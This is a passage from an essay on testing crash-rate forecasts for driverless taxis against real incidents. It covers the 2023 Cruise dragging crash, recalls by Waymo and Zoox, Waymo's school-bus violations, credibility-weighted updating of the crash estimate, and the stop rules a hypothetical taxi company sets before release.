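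Another company also can't use this result as evidence that its own system is safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early services in San Francisco and found that driverless cars from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, had a higher crash rate than Waymo's. The data covered only about a million driverless miles or fewer for each company.

### The Cruise crash

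On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was designed to move the car out of traffic. That response makes sense after a minor collision with another vehicle, but not when a person is under the car.

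A simulation that ended at the first impact would have missed the dragging, even if it predicted the crash correctly. In its recall notice to the US regulator NHTSA, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, this fault alone would use up between a tenth and all of the invented taxi company's acceptance threshold.

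A regulator can use a crash to correct a forecast only if the company describes the whole event. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of withholding information about it. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had relied on the video to inform regulators in meetings, without pointing out that the taxi had dragged the woman. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

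A similar incident, without the injury, happened in May 2025. An electric scooter rider hit a driverless taxi operated by Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, and fell beside it. The car began to move again while the rider was on the ground, but did not touch the rider a second time. Zoox recalled its software.

### School buses and other recalls

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one, and the school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 violations. None of the cars hit anyone, but NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of the Austin violations, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

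The fault came from software that Waymo had designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, according to the recall document quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. The software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car could then drive on before the lights stopped flashing. The recall covers software from a release on 20 August 2025, so an update probably introduced the fault.

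Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November. According to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer said the changes had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation. NHTSA later opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo told Reuters that it had made further improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

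At least one of the later violations had a different cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers are not a demanding benchmark here.

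The same month, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child near a school. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road between that car and the one in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked before it hit her. She reported minor injuries. In a separate recall in May 2025, Waymo had updated about 1,200 cars because they could hit chains and gates across a road.

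A forecast can fail because the model omits a scenario, gives it the wrong frequency, simulates it unrealistically, or does not count the kind of harm that occurred. The companies have not published the simulations they relied on, so the classes in the table are only the most likely ones.

| Event | What happened | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | The car drove on with a person underneath | Harm outside the model |
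| Zoox, May 2025 | The car moved off beside a fallen rider | Harm outside the model |
| Waymo's recall of May 2025 | Cars hit chains and gates | Unrealistic simulation, if the simulated sensors saw thin objects too easily |
| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | Cars drove on to avoid blocking the bus | Missing scenario |
| Waymo in Austin, January 2026 | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | Unrealistic simulation, if simulated assistants are always right |
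| Waymo in Santa Monica, January 2026 | A child ran out between queueing cars | Wrong frequency, if this is more common near schools than the model assumed |

The last event may be consistent with the forecast, since a model that predicts a few pedestrian crashes is not wrong because one happens. To check the forecast, the company would have to count how often children run out near schools and compare the count with its assumption.

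A forecast of crashes would also have left out the school bus violations, even if the simulation had reproduced them perfectly, although each one put children at risk. The company should therefore forecast some kinds of violations as well as crashes, and treat a surprising number of violations as evidence against its model.

The first public evidence about the buses came from outside Waymo. If a car's software wrongly classifies driving on as correct, nothing prompts it to record a mistake, so a company that searches only its cars' reports may miss this kind of fault. Complaints, bus cameras and police citations are useful because they don't depend on the car's records.

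### Events that can test the forecast early

The taxi company expands in stages, and its cars drive 5 million driverless miles without a serious-injury crash. If the true crash rate were at the threshold of 1 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, the chance of such a record would be 61%. At five times that rate, it would be 8%. The record is encouraging, but it is only about seven times as likely at the threshold rate as at the higher one.

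More frequent events provide stronger evidence. In 5 million miles the company expects about 5,000 conflicts. Its corrected simulation predicts that the taxi will brake late in 11% of them, and the company can measure this share on the road with a standard error of less than half a percentage point. If the real share were 13%, the company would find out long before anyone was seriously hurt. It can also check how often each type of conflict arises, how late the taxis detect pedestrians and how often they break traffic rules.

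Comparing types of crash can also reveal errors in a simulation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, without using mileage. This method can be used to study companies that do not publish their mileage, but it cannot show whether a company has too many crashes overall. The taxi company could compare its simulated and real crashes in the same way. If its simulation produced mostly side impacts but its real cars were mostly hit from behind, the model would need correcting even if it predicted the total number of crashes correctly.

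Minor events are a poor predictor of deaths unless the relationship between the two is known. The human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for each one that causes a serious injury or death, while Waymo's record has 61. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones, but there were three. This is probably partly because collisions from behind, which are often less severe, make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the benchmark.

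For another system, the error could be in the opposite direction, because near misses provide little information about pedestrians that a car fails to detect at all. Near misses are therefore best for testing the part of the forecast they measure, such as reaction time. The company still has to count serious crashes, even if they accumulate slowly.

### Updating the estimate

Insurers have long combined a prior estimate with a client's own record by credibility weighting:

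new estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × forecast, with Z = miles driven / (miles driven + K).

K is the number of miles of experience that the forecast is worth. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this kind of weighting to driverless cars whose operational design domain changes. Suppose the taxi company forecasts 5 × 10⁻⁸ serious-injury crashes per mile, or one every 20 million miles, and treats that forecast as worth 20 million miles of experience. After 5 million miles, Z is 0.2.

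| Serious-injury crashes in 5 million miles | Updated estimate per mile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Two crashes would put the estimate above the threshold. The choice of K is a judgement, and a company that trusted its simulator too much could set K so high that no realistic number of crashes would change its conclusion. A company should fix K before release, and give old evidence less weight after a software update or a move to another city.

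The company should also update each part of the forecast separately. If conflicts are 20% more common than it predicted, it should raise their frequency by 20% and keep the crash probability per conflict the same. Otherwise it might change a simulator that was working well just because the city was busier.

### Reporting and withdrawal

UN Regulation No. 185 requires the manufacturer to monitor how its vehicles perform in service, tell the approval authority promptly about serious safety occurrences, and report on its fleet periodically. The authority cannot calculate a crash rate from a list of crashes alone, so these reports will be most useful if they give the miles driven and conflicts encountered by each software version, alongside the forecast in the safety case.

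US regulators already have this difficulty. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, but Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily. The IIHS researchers had to read and code crash descriptions by hand, a method that *Rise of the machines* calls unsustainable as fleets grow. The researchers want national crash and mileage data that would allow timely comparisons.

The taxi company decides before release which results will make it stop. It considers two rules based on crash counts over 5 million miles. For the second rule, the company assumes that one crash in ten causes a serious injury, as in its forecast.

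| The company stops after | Chance at the forecast rate | Chance at the threshold rate | Chance at five times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 serious-injury crashes | 3% | 9% | 71% |
| 10 crashes of any severity | Under 0.1% | 3% | Over 99.9% |

The second rule is much better at detecting a dangerous service because it uses ten times as many events. But it would miss a service whose crashes were far more severe than expected without being more frequent, so the company adopts both rules.

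Some single events should also stop the cars, because waiting for a pattern would mean more injuries. The company will suspend the service if a taxi drives on after hitting a person, if a fault returns after the company has reported it fixed, or if nobody can tell what happened because data from the cars are missing. The service will resume only after someone outside the team that built the software has reviewed the cause.

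A company can withdraw a system partially when it understands which conditions are dangerous. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT. This would have kept the cars away from children boarding buses while most of the service continued. A partial withdrawal would have made less sense after the Cruise crash, because a car can hit a person on any street at any hour.
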